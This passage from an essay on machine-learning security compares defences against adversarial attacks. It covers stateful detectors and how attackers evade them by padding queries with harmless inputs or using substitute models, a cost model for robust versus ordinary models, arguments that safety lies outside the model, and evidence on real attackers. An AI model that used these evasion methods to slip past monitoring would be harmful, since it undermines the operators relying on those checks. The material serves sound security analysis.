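Attackers can also hide their preparation by sending harmless pictures between attempts. With 35 pictures between attempts, 25 of 100 gradient attacks on the specially trained model succeeded, up from seven. Almost all succeeded when there were enough harmless pictures to push the earlier attempts out of the detector's memory. Eykholt and colleagues reply that attackers have to guess how long the memory is. If they guess too low, they set off the alarm, and if they guess too high, they send more queries than they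 need. Seven attempts with 50 harmless pictures between them would take 300 extra queries, which would inconvenience most attackers but hardly stop them.

This kind of detector can't catch an attacker who develops the attack without testing it on the target. The attacker might send only ordinary queries, train a substitute model on the answers and prepare the attack offline. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. If the model's parameters are published, the attacker doesn't even need the ordinary queries.

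To catch someone who uses several accounts, the detector may have to compare pictures from all users. In a check for false alarms, it raised none on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. The garden shop might still get false alarms, since customers asking where their parcel is tend to use much the same words. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that such comparisons can also leak other people's messages.

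### When a robust model is worth its price

Even if an attack is possible, the drawbacks of preventing it may outweigh the benefits. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, separate security from robustness. They use "security" for the whole process and infrastructure that make a model reliable in use, including how a company maintains, checks and deploys it, and "robustness" for measures against adversarial attacks in particular. Those measures usually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

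Their cost model compares an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The average cost per prediction is then

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

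Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. Both assumptions favour the robust model. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the models break even when

z = A·p.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting the cost of the extra training.

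If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model's break-even accuracy falls sharply, to about 86.3%. If safeguards elsewhere in the product then stop nine out of ten attacks before they reach the model, p falls to about 0.1% and the break-even accuracy rises again to about 94.1%. A company with good safeguards therefore has less reason to give up accuracy for robustness.

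The formula also shows when Magika's defences would be worthwhile. Training on files with ten changed bytes lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. If a delivered virus does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that training would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of the files were attacks on Magika. If the virus does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.2%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the share of files that are attacks, which outsiders rarely know.

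Raff and colleagues advise most companies to lower p instead of building robust models. A company can require customers to register, retrain its model every few months so that prepared attacks stop working, and check a random sample of predictions to estimate how many are attacks. In one of their cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. A face recogniser that was harder to fool might have helped, but the researchers think registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been better.

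The argument is weakest on p, because attackers choose how often to attack. If a company secures everything except its model, the model becomes the easiest target and p rises. Raff and colleagues concede this and say that robustness belongs in a company's long-term plans. They also set the values in their risk table by judgement, and some now look doubtful. They put the probability of white-box attacks near zero, but anyone could download Magika. They thought it unrealistic that someone would steal a model rather than build one, but in 2026 Anthropic accused three competitors of copying Claude.

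Their exceptions cover some of these cases. They recommend work on robustness for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also say that robust machine learning was one of the few workable defenses against the attack on Cylance's antivirus software, since anyone could install the product at home and analyze how it worked.

### Harm that the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a different reason for looking beyond the model. Suppose someone asks a language model to write an email telling an employee that a deadline is near and that the project file is attached. A manager might send this email, and so might a criminal whose attachment contains malware. The model has no access to the attachment, so it could refuse to help the criminal only by refusing to write such emails for anyone.

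Writing the email doesn't require a jailbreak, so a model that resisted every jailbreak would still write it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse have to be mostly outside the model. An email scanner can examine the attachment, and a provider can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone. The scanner belongs to the recipient's company, so even a test of the provider's whole product wouldn't measure it.

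How strongly the argument applies depends on how much users lose when a model refuses every request that resembles a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. But they add that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nude images, because users lose much less from this than from a refusal to write emails. They keep an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

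*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) accepts several of the original essay's points but objects to a blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that someone has to work out which is best in each case. That seems right, and the original essay doesn't really deny it, since it says that testing and training models is still useful. The essay also limits its claim mainly to misuse and says the claim applies "less strongly" to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. In the planted review, for instance, the model does see the hostile text. The essay therefore gives good reason not to treat a jailbreak score as a measure of safety, but only a weak argument against measuring a model's resistance to attack.

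### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied how people attack machine learning systems in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples or gradients. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the rest, the researchers found old tricks such as blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

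Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The system delays its response, so spammers may not know which action gave them away, or that a model was involved. The researchers argue that a threat model should therefore describe the whole system. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, though the usual tests of a model would reject such defences.

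The phishing data contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss a successful gradient attack, which could make the detector confident that a fake page is genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients and say they can't prove it either way.

A later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), applies the argument to software that watches a company's network for intruders. Because outsiders can't see the model's gradients, query it, or change one feature of their network traffic without affecting others, the paper recommends against expensive defences. But it also says simple, blind changes to the traffic are the most practical attack. Those changes are still inputs that make a model err, so they are a reason to keep testing the model, but with different attacks.

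Nasr and colleagues give a similar answer in their work on Magika. An attacker without gradients could change bytes at random, keep whichever version does best and repeat. Gradients make the search more efficient, but either attacker can find the errors. The point is even clearer with language models, because people write jailbreaks and planted instructions in plain words. Someone who wants to know what the garden shop's customers can get away with needs to attack the model through its input, but can do so without computing a gradient.

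There is also room to disagree about how to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. If time matters more to a criminal than the number of queries, the third-placed team had the better attack, and a defence that only doubles the number of queries needed may not deter anyone.

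### What evidence could settle

Better data could resolve some of these disagreements. Companies could record how often attackers obtain a model's parameters, how many inputs in a random sample are deliberate attacks, and how often monitoring catches attackers who know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an incident. Without it, even a diligent company might undercount them. The answers will differ between products. For example, attackers get almost no feedback from a hospital's access monitor but get a response to every attempt from a public chatbot.

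Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data, because people use tests to decide different things.

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What to test | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist | Why the model fails | The model alone | Full access |
| A buyer | What attackers could do to the buyer's service | The product, with the buyer's own settings | What customers and outsiders have |
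| A regulator | Whether a company has met its duty | Whatever the company is responsible for | Access that the company can't reliably prevent |
| A developer about to publish parameters | What anyone could do with a copy | The model alone, including after retraining | Full access, with no time limit |

A scientist studying how a model responds to adversarial inputs gains nothing from a filter that blocks them. Raff and colleagues, who recommend against robust models for most companies, still call research on adversarial attacks fundamentally important because it investigates what models learn and why. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether any criminal would use the attack, unless a paper then presents the result as a danger to hospitals. Most of the complaints by Eykholt and colleagues are about such claims.

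For a buyer such as the garden shop, the product test matters more. A jailbreak score for the bare model doesn't show whether the refund tool checks the order record. The shop should still ask the provider for the model's results without safeguards, since the shop may later change a filter or attackers may learn to evade it. If two services do equally well as products, the one with the more robust model is better protected when a filter fails.

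Regulators have to consider both the model and the product. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Downstream safety is the traditional engineering approach of assessing a system where people will use it, for example a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. Upstream safety covers what a general model might do across many uses, such as explaining how to make a bomb. A regulator who approved the car's vision model without testing the car might not find out whether the car's memory kept signs in view. One who tested only a provider's chatbot would learn little about the recruitment software that another company builds on the same model. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this split.

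A developer that publishes a model's parameters benefits least from testing the whole product. Before release, it should instead try to retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, because some users will. If someone finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.
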